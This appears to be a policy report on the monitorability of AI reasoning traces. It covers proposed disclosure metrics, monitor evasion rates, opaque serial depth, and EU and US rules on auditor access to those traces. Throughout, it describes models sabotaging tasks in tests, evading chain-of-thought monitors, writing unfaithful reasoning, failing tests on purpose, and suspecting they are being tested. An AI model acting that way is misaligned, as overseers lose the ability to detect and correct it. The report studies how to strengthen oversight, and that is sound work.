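The most detailed plan for such reporting is in a paper that Davies and Guest presented in July 2026 and Davies and Bearman updated in November. It treats monitoring as dependent on a chain of five conditions: the model must need written reasoning for complex tasks, the reasoning must be readable, it must reflect the model's computation, a monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the reasoning must improve on watching the actions alone. For the first condition, the plan relies on access to raw traces and architectural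 details. For each of the other four, the developer would publish a measurement every quarter or with every new model.

### Four measurements

Naturalness measures whether people can still read the traces. An AI grader, calibrated against human ratings, scores each trace from 0 (unintelligible) to 4 (easy to follow), and the developer publishes the average for each type of task. The score does not depend on whether the reasoning is correct or honest. The July version of the paper instead proposed measuring the share of tokens in human language, which could have missed strange text made up of English words, such as "we also must ensure marinade" from GPT-5's reasoning.

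An average can hide the traces that matter most. Suppose the grader scores 100 traces. The average is 3.6 if 60 get a 4 and 40 get a 3, but it is also 3.6 if 90 get a 4 and ten get a 0, in which case a tenth of the traces are unreadable. The score also covers only tasks that the model solves, so it would leave out the model's reasoning on any test it failed on purpose.

Faithfulness measures whether the trace reflects the model's actual reasoning. A model may settle on an answer and then write a justification for it. It may need the extra computation that comes with writing more tokens, even though the words don't describe that computation. Or it may hide information in its choice of words. Each of these failures needs its own test. The results below are invented, for a model that normally solves 80% of its problems:

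| Test | What the researchers do | Reassuring result | Worrying result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hint | Find 200 cases in which a hint changed the answer | 180 traces mention the hint | 50 traces mention the hint |
| Necessity | Cut or alter the trace | Accuracy falls to 35% | Accuracy stays at 78% |
| Paraphrase | Reword the trace but keep its meaning | Accuracy stays at 79% | Accuracy falls to 55% |

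A fall in accuracy is a good sign in the necessity test but a bad sign in the paraphrase test, so a single average would mean very little. Davies and Bearman want developers to report the results of all three tests, in several subjects, before and after post-training (the later stages of training, including reinforcement learning). The comparison would show whether post-training had made the traces less faithful.

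The evasion rate is the share of harmful behaviour that gets past the monitor. If a model sabotages 200 tasks and the monitor flags 170 of them, the evasion rate is 15%. The definition doesn't cover false alarms, which is a serious omission. Suppose this monitor also flags 2% of honest tasks, or 20,000 in every million. The company could make the monitor more sensitive and cut the evasion rate to 5%, but if it then flagged 10% of honest tasks, staff would have 100,000 false alarms to check in every million. The company might report the evasion rate for the more sensitive version but use the less sensitive one.

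Davies and Bearman ask developers to explain how the tested monitor differs from the one in use. OpenAI did this for GPT-6 Astra. In its test, OpenAI told the model to sabotage simulated company services, and a very sensitive monitor that saw everything missed almost none of the successful attempts. The system OpenAI actually runs sorts alerts by priority and pages the security team only for the most urgent ones, and Astra sometimes stayed below that level. Publishing only the first result would have been accurate but misleading.

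Uplift measures how much access to a model's reasoning improves monitoring. The developer tests monitors that see only the actions, only the reasoning, or both. Suppose a monitor catches 50% of one model's sabotage from its actions alone and 80% when it can also read the reasoning. The uplift is 30 points. If the figures for another model are 75% and 85%, the uplift is only 10 points, even though this model is easier to monitor. Uplift can shrink because the reasoning has become less informative or because the actions have become more informative, so developers need to publish the monitors' scores as well as the uplift.

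Uplift can also be negative. The UK's AISI used GPT-6.2 Astra to monitor records of GPT-6 Astra's behaviour in a security simulation. According to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), the monitor missed 19% of the violations when it was given only the actions and 51% when it was also given the raw reasoning, an uplift of −32 points. OpenAI's system card does not give the number of records or explain the result.

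AISI warned that models from the same family may share blind spots. It had little choice of monitor because OpenAI had temporarily asked it to process raw reasoning only with OpenAI's models. The excuses in the reasoning may also have misled the monitor. Davies and Bearman list this as a known way for monitoring to fail, citing an Anthropic review of security incidents. They want developers to include a test with biased reasoning and to report each scenario separately. If a company averaged AISI's result with two tests in which reasoning helped by 40 and 30 points, it could report an uplift of about 13 points without revealing that reasoning had hurt in one of the tests.

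### How the authors chose the indicators

Davies and Guest drew their 21 candidate disclosures from research papers and developers' own reports, and scored each one from 1 to 5 on five criteria:

- how much it reveals about monitorability
- whether a validated way to measure it exists
- whether an outsider could verify it
- how easily the developer could collect it
- how likely developers would be to publish it

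Davies assigned the scores and Guest reviewed them. They then showed the top-scoring indicators to about ten researchers, including some at frontier companies, and asked whether the scores were reasonable and whether anything was missing. For most of the five conditions, they picked the indicator with the highest total.

The method has weaknesses. The authors defined only the scores 1 and 5, so the scores in between are judgement calls, and nobody else scored the list independently. The researchers they consulted saw only the selected indicators, so they had little chance to argue that a low-scoring one deserved a higher score. Naturalness also tied with a measure of how much the model writes, and uplift tied with the computing power used per reasoning token. The authors chose the more direct measure each time.

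Naturalness, detection and uplift still lead their groups without the two of the five criteria that might reward whatever is convenient for companies. Dropping those two also removes both ties.

A bigger limitation is that the chosen indicators mostly show whether traces have become less useful, not why. Training pressure on the chain of thought got the top score for informativeness because it is the best-documented cause of hidden reasoning, but it got the bottom score for verifiability and finished with 12 points out of 25. To find out whether a model was trained under this pressure, readers of system cards would still depend on someone who could examine the training records.

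### What the companies publish

Davies and Bearman compared their indicators with what the three leading developers had published by mid-October 2026:

| Indicator | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to traces and architecture | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Naturalness | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Faithfulness | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Detection | Partial | Partial | Partial |
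| Uplift | Full | Full | Full |

"Partial" typically means that a company covered only one subject or method, published the result in a research paper instead of a system card, or gave a summary instead of the data. The full marks for uplift look generous. The paper's evidence for Anthropic is a comparison on one evaluation, SHADE-Arena, with and without access to the reasoning, but the paper's own definition requires three kinds of monitor and several scenarios.

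Developers have only recently started to report uplift regularly. Davies and Bearman credit OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) with being the first to include it in an ordinary model release. OpenAI now reports g-mean² scores for all three kinds of monitor, using the tests that Guan, Wang and colleagues introduced in *Monitoring Monitorability*. Google DeepMind also compares the three kinds of monitor and rates legibility on a scale like the one Davies and Bearman propose, but it doesn't systematically report faithfulness. Anthropic reports a score for unfaithful thinking, taken from an automated audit of its models' behaviour. The audit consistently finds some unfaithful thinking, though less in more powerful models.

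These results don't show whose model is easiest to monitor, because the companies use different tasks, monitors and definitions. The problem remains even when all three report on the same property. Controllability is how well a model can follow instructions about its own reasoning, and a low score is better because such a model would probably struggle to hide its plans. The GPT-5.4 figures in this table come from The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning*:

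| Model | Controllability | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 0.3% at 10,000 characters | GPT-5.2 Thinking: 0.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 60.9% at 750 to 1,250 tokens | GPT-5.6 Sol: 16.1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | "Slightly increased" with the best prompt | Claude Mythos Preview |
| Gemini 4 Argon | No higher, adjusted for length | Gemini 3.1 Pro |

OpenAI's controllability scores of 0.3% and 60.9%, six months apart, are not directly comparable because they were measured at different trace lengths. Ten thousand characters is roughly 2,500 tokens, and longer traces are harder to control. A fairer comparison for Astra is the older GPT-5.5, which scored 1.7% at the same length, and the rise is still very large. Anthropic and Google compare their models only with their own earlier ones, so a reader can't rank the three companies. All three could fix this by running CoT-Control, the open-source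 test behind OpenAI's figures, at the same trace lengths.

Even a comparison between two models from the same company can be misleading. One of OpenAI's tests checks whether a model gets confirmation before it acts. At medium reasoning effort, monitors that were given only the models' actions scored higher with Astra than with Sol. OpenAI examined the runs and found that most of the difference came from two Sol runs that had confused the monitor, so it told readers not to treat the result as an improvement.

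OpenAI's rule for tests of this kind is to leave out any result with fewer than three cases of misbehaviour. With exactly three cases, a monitor that clears 90% of honest runs can score only 0, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, depending on how many of the three it catches. A single case can therefore change a bad score into a fairly good one.

### How much a model can do without writing

The four measurements do little to explain why a model might stop needing its chain of thought. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies AI safety, addressed this a week after Astra's release. In its *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), it asked companies to report a property of their models' design called opaque serial depth.

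The term comes from Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*. It means the length of the longest calculation that a model can do without readable intermediate steps. Put more simply, it is how many steps in a row the model can take before it has to put something into words. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a rough formula for a standard Transformer:

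depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ w + log₂ n + 17)

Here w is the number of values the model uses to represent each token, and n is the number of tokens it is processing. Both logarithms are rounded up. An invented model with 60 layers, a w of 8,192 and an n of 131,072 has a depth of 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. The table shows how different changes would affect it:

| Change to the design | Opaque serial depth |
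|---|---|
| None | 5,160 |
| Double w | 5,400 |
| Run the layers four times per token (a looped model) | 20,640 |
| Pass internal values forward for 1,000 steps without writing | 5,160,000 |

Widening the model hardly matters, while looping can matter a lot. According to Redwood, no open-source model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000. No company has confirmed using the last design in the table, latent reasoning, in a frontier model.

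A company can calculate the depth before it trains a model, when the design is still easy to change. But depth measures only how much hidden reasoning a model could do, not how much it does, and training can make traces less readable without changing the depth. The formula also has flaws. Redwood thinks its definition makes one open model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, look deeper than it should.

The dispute over Astra shows why outsiders would want this number. Redwood considered the public evidence consistent with the view that a deeper architecture had contributed significantly to making Astra harder to monitor. OpenAI had written in the system card that it was "quite confident" that architecture did not explain Astra's greater control over its reasoning, a narrower claim than one about monitorability as a whole. By November, according to Inc. Russia, OpenAI researchers were naming architecture as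 one cause of the decline in transparency from GPT-5 to Astra, along with training methods and efforts to save computing power. A verified figure in September would have given outsiders more evidence for judging the role of architecture.

Redwood suggests that evaluators could verify the depth by interviewing the company's staff, without seeing the architecture. Staff could also tell the evaluators in confidence if the company gave a false figure. This seems workable if employees feel safe enough to speak. The reports would cover every general-purpose model at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier, including internal prototypes that might never have a system card.

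### Who checks the evidence

Redwood Research also wants companies to share their evidence on monitorability regularly, perhaps every six months, and to show outside experts the unredacted results. The experts would check whether each company had described its experiments accurately, run their own experiments, and publish their findings with intellectual property redacted. Some tests would tell a model to hide its plans from a monitor, and others would train it to hide them, partly in case the model was pretending to be bad at hiding. Companies would also publish a policy on which designs they consider risky and what evidence they would need before using one.

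The Frontier Model Forum had asked for much less in January. Its brief recommends that developers agree on standard evaluations and then report their results in model cards "as appropriate". It also advises them to treat monitorability as a key safety feature and, all else being equal, to prefer architectures that need written reasoning. But it says other considerations may override these recommendations, and it doesn't mention any outside check. The Forum may have asked for less because its members would have to follow the advice. Still, its endorsement of publishing scores is useful because it is the leading developers' industry body.

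Rohin Shah and Anca Dragan of Google DeepMind went further than the Forum in September. Their essay *The case for reasoning transparency*, published by the DeepMind Institute, argues for keeping models' reasoning open to monitoring. According to Davies and Bearman's summary, Shah and Dragan want better measurement, closer scrutiny of training practices, and commitments or possibly regulation to preserve transparent architectures. A developer that moved away from written reasoning would have to show that its models could be monitored as well as before.

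That last demand puts the burden of proof on the developer. Under the Forum's approach, a company could adopt a looped design because it was faster and report lower scores afterwards, whereas under Shah and Dragan's it would need good evidence before adopting it. Redwood's proposal is between the two, since each company would set its own standard of evidence but would have to publish it.

### Which figures outsiders can check

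Almost all of these plans depend on numbers that come from hidden text. An outsider without raw traces can check surprisingly few of them:

| Published figure | What an outsider can check without raw traces | What a full check needs |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the reasoning | All of it, from the token counts | Nothing more |
| Catch rate from actions alone | All of it, if the test is public | Nothing more |
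| Naturalness | Nothing | Raw traces |
| Hint test | How often the hint changed the answer | Raw traces |
| Necessity and paraphrase tests | Nothing | Raw traces and a way to alter them |
| Controllability | Nothing | Raw traces |
| Uplift | The score from actions alone | Raw traces |
| Performance of the company's own monitors | Nothing | Access to the monitors and their records |
| Ability without written reasoning | Nothing, unless the company offers that setting | A version with reasoning switched off |
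| Opaque serial depth | Nothing for a closed model | Architectural details or staff interviews |

OpenAI attributes most of Astra's decline in monitorability to shorter reasoning. Any customer could check whether Astra's reasoning traces are shorter by giving Astra and Sol the same tasks and comparing the number of reasoning tokens. This comparison wouldn't show whether the shorter traces leave out evidence that a monitor needs.

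Summaries can't replace the raw text in these checks, because a readable summary of gibberish would still get a good naturalness score.

Some faithfulness tests require the evaluator to edit the reasoning traces as well as read them. In a paraphrase test, the evaluator rewords the reasoning and makes the model continue from the new version. A customer can't do this with an encrypted copy, nor can an evaluator who receives traces through an interface that only returns text. Any access agreement should therefore specify whether the evaluator can edit the reasoning.

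Outsiders can partly work around this problem. Davies and Bearman cite work by Mayne and colleagues, who evaluated 18 frontier models from outside and found that the models' explanations of themselves helped to predict their behaviour. This is useful evidence about explanations, but it can't confirm the figure a company reports for its hidden traces.

Davies and Guest gave naturalness and the three faithfulness tests 4 out of 5 for external verifiability. Those scores make sense only if outsiders already have the traces. Publishing the measurements therefore works well alongside access to the traces but is a poor substitute for it.

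### Gaming the numbers

Once a score affects a company's reputation, the company has a reason to improve the score without improving the model. Naturalness is probably the most dangerous score to target, because the easiest way to raise it is to reward traces that read well. The Forum advises against training traces to "look nice".

A company can also inflate the reported uplift without changing the model. In the earlier example of a model that is easy to monitor, the monitor caught 75% of sabotage from the actions alone and 85% when it also saw the reasoning, an uplift of 10 points. If the company used a weaker monitor for the actions, and it caught only 50%, the reported uplift would rise to 35 points.

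Davies and Bearman deliberately don't say which tests developers should run, partly because a fixed test is easier to train for. But this freedom lets a company choose its most flattering result. If it ran five reasonable hint tests and found the hint mentioned in 40%, 55%, 60%, 70% and 85% of traces, it could publish only the 85% figure without saying anything false. The freedom also makes it harder for readers to compare companies, which Davies and Bearman want them to be able to do.

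They argue that reporting several indicators together offers some protection. A company that had polished its traces might report excellent naturalness but also that its monitor missed more sabotage than before, and readers would notice the mismatch. This works only if the company is honest about at least one of the two. A stronger safeguard would be for outside evaluators to keep some of the tests secret and run them on raw traces, so that the company couldn't train for them or choose which results to report.

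### Reporting a decline and releasing the model anyway

OpenAI reported Astra's decline on the day it released the model, which raises the question of what the reporting achieved. Rodriguez (2026) objects in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* that OpenAI released the model even though its safety testers had been unable to establish whether it was safe.

The system card supports a slightly weaker version of this. Apollo Research wrote that Astra's low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence that the model was aligned or misaligned. Apollo tested Astra for only three days, and 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the level of reasoning effort, included a stated suspicion that the model was being tested. Apollo was describing the limits of its tests, not judging whether OpenAI should release the model.

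OpenAI argued in its defence that a model's alignment matters more than anyone's ability to monitor it. It noted that Astra had respected security and safety restrictions more often than Sol, and that the worst monitoring results came mainly from tests where it had told the model to evade its monitors. The argument is reasonable, but it relies on alignment tests, which are less convincing for a model that often suspects it is being tested. Good monitoring would have been one way to resolve that doubt.

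The disclosure drew public criticism and gave Redwood a concrete case for its proposal a week later. In October, Google DeepMind published detailed monitorability results for Gemini 4 Argon and conceded that the model was "more challenging" to monitor than earlier ones, although there is no evidence that OpenAI's example prompted this. Without the published results, outsiders might have learned of the decline only after a monitor had failed.

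But it did not stop the decline. According to thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI reported in November that GPT-6.2 Astra was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, and showed more signs of knowing when it was being tested. OpenAI released that model too. In September, OpenAI had promised to limit further decline but had not said what the limit was, so readers who had only that promise could not tell how close GPT-6.2 had come to breaking it.

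Preserving monitorability also costs money. OpenAI's researchers have found that a smaller model with a long chain of thought can sometimes match a larger model with a short one, according to Inc. Russia. The smaller model is easier to monitor but needs more computing power. A company may not want to pay for this if its rivals don't. Davies and Bearman hope that shared reporting will reassure each company that the others are paying too. This would work only if companies could compare and believe one another's figures, and at present they can do neither very well.

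## Laws and official commitments on access for auditors

A law could require companies to let someone check what they publish about their models' reasoning. Neither the EU's AI Act nor any of the three American state laws on frontier AI mentions reasoning traces. But the European Commission has broad power to demand access to models, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028.

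These laws impose three kinds of duty. A duty to publish requires the company to release a document to the public, such as a safety framework. A duty to report requires it to send information to a regulator, often in confidence. Under both of these duties, the company decides how to describe its traces. A duty to admit an auditor lets an outsider examine the evidence. The table covers only the third duty.

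| Instrument | Mentions reasoning traces | Who can ask for them | Who must provide them | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | No | The Commission and experts it appoints | Developers of general-purpose models | Fines |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes | Outside evaluators the company selects | Companies that signed | No penalty under the Code itself |
| Illinois SB 315 | No | An auditor the company hires | Developers with revenue over $500 million | Fines if no audit takes place |
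| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No | Nobody | Nobody | Not applicable |
| White House Accord | No | An auditor, if its contract allows | Six companies, voluntarily | No penalty |

### The European Commission's power

The AI Act covers general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task. According to the European Commission's *Article 92* page, its AI Office may evaluate such a model to check whether the developer is complying with the Act, if the information the Office already has is insufficient. It may also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning a danger large enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission can fine a developer that refuses access, and the Act as passed in 2024 caps these fines at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could not enforce these rules until August 2, 2026, according to the Future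 of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which has taken effect, lists what the European Commission can ask for, including a model's weights, its source code, the servers that run it and "all levels of access granted to employees". A company whose own staff read raw traces would therefore struggle to argue that the Commission can't. The Commission can also ask to change the state of the system while the model is working. Its experts could then edit a trace partway through and see whether the answer changes, as some faithfulness tests require.

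The regulation concerns access to a model, so it most clearly covers traces the model writes in response to the Commission's own prompts. Old transcripts from training or internal use are a harder case, because they record what the model did earlier. The Commission could argue that internal access includes them, or request them under Article 91, which gives it a separate power to demand information.

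Two other provisions address problems that voluntary evaluators have faced. The Commission can make a company switch off logging where necessary, so that the company can't see what the evaluators are looking for. When it appoints experts, it must also consider any contracts they have had with AI developers in at least the previous 12 months. This protects the experts' independence, but it could count against METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, whose agreements with developers have given them the most experience of this work.

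In an urgent case, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings. It needs initial evidence that the developer has broken the Act, and either a risk of serious damage or another public interest reason to act. For a company about to release a new model, this could be a much greater threat than a fine.

### What the Code of Practice adds

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) gives developers one way to show they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter applies to the few companies with the most advanced models. Signing is optional. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, while Meta declined.

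The chapter mentions chains of thought in four places:

- **Evaluation after release (Measure 3.5).** Companies give "an adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to their most capable models and to those models' chains of thought, "if available". The evaluators also get a version with the fewest safeguards and its chains of thought.
- **Evaluation before release (Appendix 3.4).** Evaluation teams get access to chains of thought "as appropriate", and 20 business days is enough time for most evaluations. Appendix 3.5 extends these terms to outside evaluators.
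- **Reports to the AI Office (Measure 7.5).** Companies report changes that affect how well their safeguards work, for example if a model's chain of thought becomes harder for people to read.
- **Safeguards (Measure 5.1).** Companies might remove training data that could make chains of thought unfaithful, or develop ways to make the reasoning more transparent.

Measure 3.5 is the clearest official commitment to let outsiders read traces, and its terms on publication are good. The company can't delay or block an evaluator's findings for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk. OpenAI had much more control over METR's post on GPT-5.6 Sol, which METR couldn't publish without OpenAI's approval. Companies also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and not to train models on the evaluators' tests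 without permission.

The wording is ambiguous, however. The Code doesn't specify raw text, so a company might offer summaries, although the chapter refers elsewhere to "hidden chains-of-thought", which suggests that raw text is intended. "If available" presumably exempts models that don't write any reasoning, but a company could read it as exempting reasoning that it has chosen not to release.

A company can also skip outside evaluation if the new model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. The new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor gains that don't materially add to the risk, and must have no known difference that would foreseeably make it more dangerous. A model that is no more capable but much harder to monitor shouldn't qualify, though the company makes the initial judgement.

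Under the duty to report, the AI Office receives the company's full report on each model, with no redactions except those that national security laws require. The company publishes a summary only if this is necessary to deal with systemic risks. The full report includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the Office can ask for more. The Code doesn't specify whether these samples include the reasoning. The company also keeps a detailed description of the model's architecture, which the Office can request. This description would help the Office judge how far to trust the reasoning traces.

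There is no separate fine for breaking the Code. A company that signed the Code and then refused access would lose some of its evidence that it complies with the Act, and the Commission could use its binding powers in response.

### Three American state laws

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, mainly require developers to publish and report information. Developers must describe how they use outside evaluators but don't have to use any, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Neither law would entitle an evaluator to reasoning traces that a company refused to share.

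Illinois went further in July 2026, when its governor signed SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. From January 1, 2028, the act requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Large developers are companies with annual revenue above $500 million that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result.

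The auditor checks whether the company has met the Act's requirements, which include publishing a safety framework and following it. The framework must cover the risks of using models inside the company, including the risk that a model evades the company's oversight. The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the audit. The company may require the auditor to read the material on its premises, and may forbid copying or note-taking.

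The company then publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report within 30 days of receiving it. DLA Piper (2026) points out that the company must keep the unredacted report while the model is in use and for five years afterwards, but that no state body has an explicit right to it. The state may therefore see only what the company publishes.

Illinois also requires companies to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours. Such incidents include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of a catastrophe. A company might discover such an incident by reading a trace, but its report doesn't have to include the trace, only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and a short description.

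### An Illinois auditor asks for traces

Suppose that in March 2028 an auditor is examining a company with annual revenue of $20 billion. The company has promised in its framework that an AI monitor reads the reasoning of every agent used inside the company and alerts staff to any attempt to escape oversight. The auditor asks for the raw traces of 1,000 runs that the monitor flagged and 1,000 randomly chosen runs that it didn't flag. The company refuses and offers summaries and the monitor's statistics instead.

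The company and its auditor would first dispute whether the traces are "reasonably necessary". The auditor has a strong case, because summaries can't show what the monitor missed in the original text. The case would be much weaker if the company's framework had promised only to monitor the agents' actions. A company can therefore limit what its auditor may demand by promising less, although it must publish a justification for any material change to its framework.

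Trade secrets would be a poor reason for the company to refuse access, because the Act lets it protect them with on-site reading and confidentiality terms. These protections suggest that legislators expected auditors to see sensitive material.

If the company still refuses, the auditor can't fine it, but has three other options:

1. **Report the refusal.** The duty to give access is among the requirements that the auditor is checking, so the auditor can describe the refusal as a breach. The company must publish the report. It can redact trade secrets, but it generally has to describe and justify each redaction.
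2. **Resign.** The company would then have no audit and could face a penalty. It could avoid this by hiring another auditor who accepts summaries.
3. **Tell the attorney general.** The confidentiality terms might forbid this, and the Act's whistleblower protections cover certain employees of the developer, not its auditor. An employee who assesses safety incidents could report the refusal with more protection.

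Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, only the attorney general can sue for a penalty. An earlier text of the act lists failing to have an audit done as a punishable violation, but not withholding material from the auditor. The attorney general would probably have to argue that an audit done without the necessary material isn't the audit the law requires. That argument is plausible, but no court has tested it.

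Even if it succeeded, the penalty would be at most $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Carahsoft, which sells technology to governments, gives the same amounts for the law as signed. For this company, $1 million is 0.005% of annual revenue, while the EU's maximum fine for refusing the Commission would be $600 million. In Illinois, a published report accusing the company of hiding evidence would probably harm it more than the fine.

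### The White House Accord and federal proposals

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company promises internal controls, a team to check them, an independent board committee, and an "independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls and monitoring work as intended.

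The accord doesn't give auditors a right to raw traces, even if a company's monitoring depends on them. It also doesn't specify who chooses the auditors or what standards they apply, as NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement* (2026) points out. The accord isn't legally binding, though Trump called it "morally binding".

The accord still marks a change in the administration's position. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience" (Eastland, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*). The accord also acknowledges that it may make sense to turn the steps into law over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

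In December the six companies agreed to hire their external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for their safety controls by January 31, 2027, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. The auditors may start work before the standards exist. The companies have no deadline for finishing the audits, so a company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract, even if the auditor never reads a model's reasoning trace.

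The federal government also tests some models itself. In May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Axios, *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). But *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the White House planned to share its rules for vetting new models only with selected companies. The public therefore can't tell whether those rules let government testers read raw reasoning.

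Congress could create a firmer duty. DLA Piper lists the Great American AI Act, a bipartisan discussion draft, among proposals for independent audits. In November, Dario Amodei of Anthropic proposed legislation that would require outside testing, place evaluators inside the leading companies, and let the government block risky training. Under such a law, a company couldn't end its evaluators' access at will. Illinois would accept a federal audit in place of its own only if the federal requirements were substantially equivalent or stricter.

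### Who would check the auditors?

A right of access doesn't help much if the auditor doesn't use it, and a company that chooses its own auditor may prefer one who asks for less access.

Under one proposal, the government would set the safety results it wants and license private organisations to check whether companies achieve them. Each company would have to hire one of these organisations. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have called this approach a regulatory market. Competition might produce better ways of reading traces than a government department would. But the organisations might also compete to be lenient, so the government would have to be willing to revoke licences.

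Brundage and colleagues propose an "auditor of auditors" modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. Congress created that board in 2002, after accounting scandals such as Enron's, to set standards for the firms that audit listed companies and to inspect their work. The AI version would be a non-profit that writes its own standards, subject to government approval, and could withdraw an auditor's accreditation.

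The body could close the largest gap in the Illinois example by requiring auditors to read a random sample of raw traces before they approve any monitor that depends on reasoning. The company couldn't then avoid a request for traces by changing auditors, because every accredited auditor would have to make one. Illinois already requires audits to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", so such a standard might take effect there without a new law.

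Brundage and colleagues also suggest that governments require audits of the companies they buy AI from. This would put pressure on those companies without creating a general legal duty, since a company that refused could still sell to everyone else. It would work best on companies that depend on government contracts.

### Should access be compulsory?

The main argument for requiring access by law is that a company can withdraw or narrow voluntary access when an evaluator most needs it. Brundage and colleagues note that most current arrangements are individual contracts whose terms the public rarely sees, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of evaluations. When Apollo and OpenAI disagreed about the scope of Apollo's assessment, Apollo could complain publicly, but no regulator could settle the dispute. A legal duty would also apply to companies that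 never volunteer, so a company that shared its traces wouldn't be taking a commercial risk that its rivals avoided.

A law can set a minimum level of access and still leave companies free to offer more. Opponents can argue that voluntary access has produced nearly all the findings so far, and that companies may cooperate less once lawyers are involved. The risk is real, because a company under a legal duty might hand over only what the law requires, whereas OpenAI agreed to supply more transcripts as METR's Hugging Face investigation went on.

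A more serious objection concerns trade secrets. A government that can demand every kind of access an employee has could learn how a company trains its next model, and officials might leak this or use it to help a domestic rival. The EU requires its experts to keep such information confidential and maintain good security. But if the Commission makes a company switch off its logs, the company loses a record that could help it trace a leak. It would be safer for an independent body to keep the logs and open them only if someone suspected a leak.

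Illinois reduces this risk by having a private auditor, rather than the state, read the material, but the state then can't easily check the auditor's work. An overseer of auditors could inspect a sample of that work, so that only a few officials would see company secrets.

Users' data needs separate protection. Ansari (2026) observes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring individual uses of a model affects privacy much more than monitoring its training does. A law could therefore give auditors the developer's tests and training records first, and require a stronger justification for customers' conversations. In the Illinois example, the auditor could check the company's internal monitor without reading any of those conversations.

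Compulsory access may also miss some of the relevant models. The Illinois law applies only above 10²⁶ training operations, and the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk above 10²⁵. Ansari points out that a model can make up for less training by reasoning for longer in use. In his example, an ability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might need only 10²⁴, which is below both thresholds. The rules could therefore miss the models that rely most on written reasoning. Thresholds based on a model's abilities would avoid this, but abilities are harder to measure than training operations.

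A law about chains of thought could soon be out of date, since GPT-6 Astra already solves many problems without writing any reasoning. General wording lasts longer. Illinois's "all materials reasonably necessary" would cover activations or architectural details if auditors came to need those instead, but it also gives a company more room to dispute each request. A law could use general wording and list raw traces as one example of what an auditor may demand.

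### Laws to preserve readable reasoning

Requiring companies to show auditors their models' chains of thought could discourage them from building models that write one, if models that reason silently are exempt and therefore less trouble. *Policy Options for Preserving Chain of Thought Monitorability*, a report by Delaney, Guest and Araujo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, addresses the related problem of competitive pressure to build models that reason silently.

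One argument is that the right policy depends on how the "monitorability tax", the cost to a developer of keeping its models' reasoning readable, compares with the benefit to society. An invented example with two companies shows why. Each company that pays the tax creates a benefit worth 3 for itself and 3 for its rival, perhaps because the public trusts the industry more. If neither pays, both get 0.

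| Tax | Each company's result if both pay | If only one pays |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | Payer gets 1, rival gets 3 |
| 5 | 1 | Payer gets −2, rival gets 3 |
| 7 | −1 | Payer gets −4, rival gets 3 |

With a tax of 2, each company does better by paying, whatever its rival does, so no law is necessary. With a tax of 5, both would benefit from an agreement to pay, but each would gain by secretly breaking it. They would need a way to check on each other, such as letting an inspector examine their architectures and traces. With a tax of 7, the companies wouldn't agree even if they trusted each other, and a law would make sense only if the benefit to everyone else were large enough.

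Because nobody knows how large the tax will be, Delaney and colleagues recommend steps that would be useful whatever its size. Developers would publish monitorability results in their system cards, and governments would start developing ways to verify compliance. Outside researchers would look for ways to monitor and control new model designs in case readable reasoning disappears.

A national law could disadvantage a country's own companies, so Delaney and colleagues also consider international agreements. Such agreements would be the hardest to verify. Ansari assessed 20 ways to govern AI models in use, including monitoring their chains of thought, and rated none of them adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself and wants to cheat.
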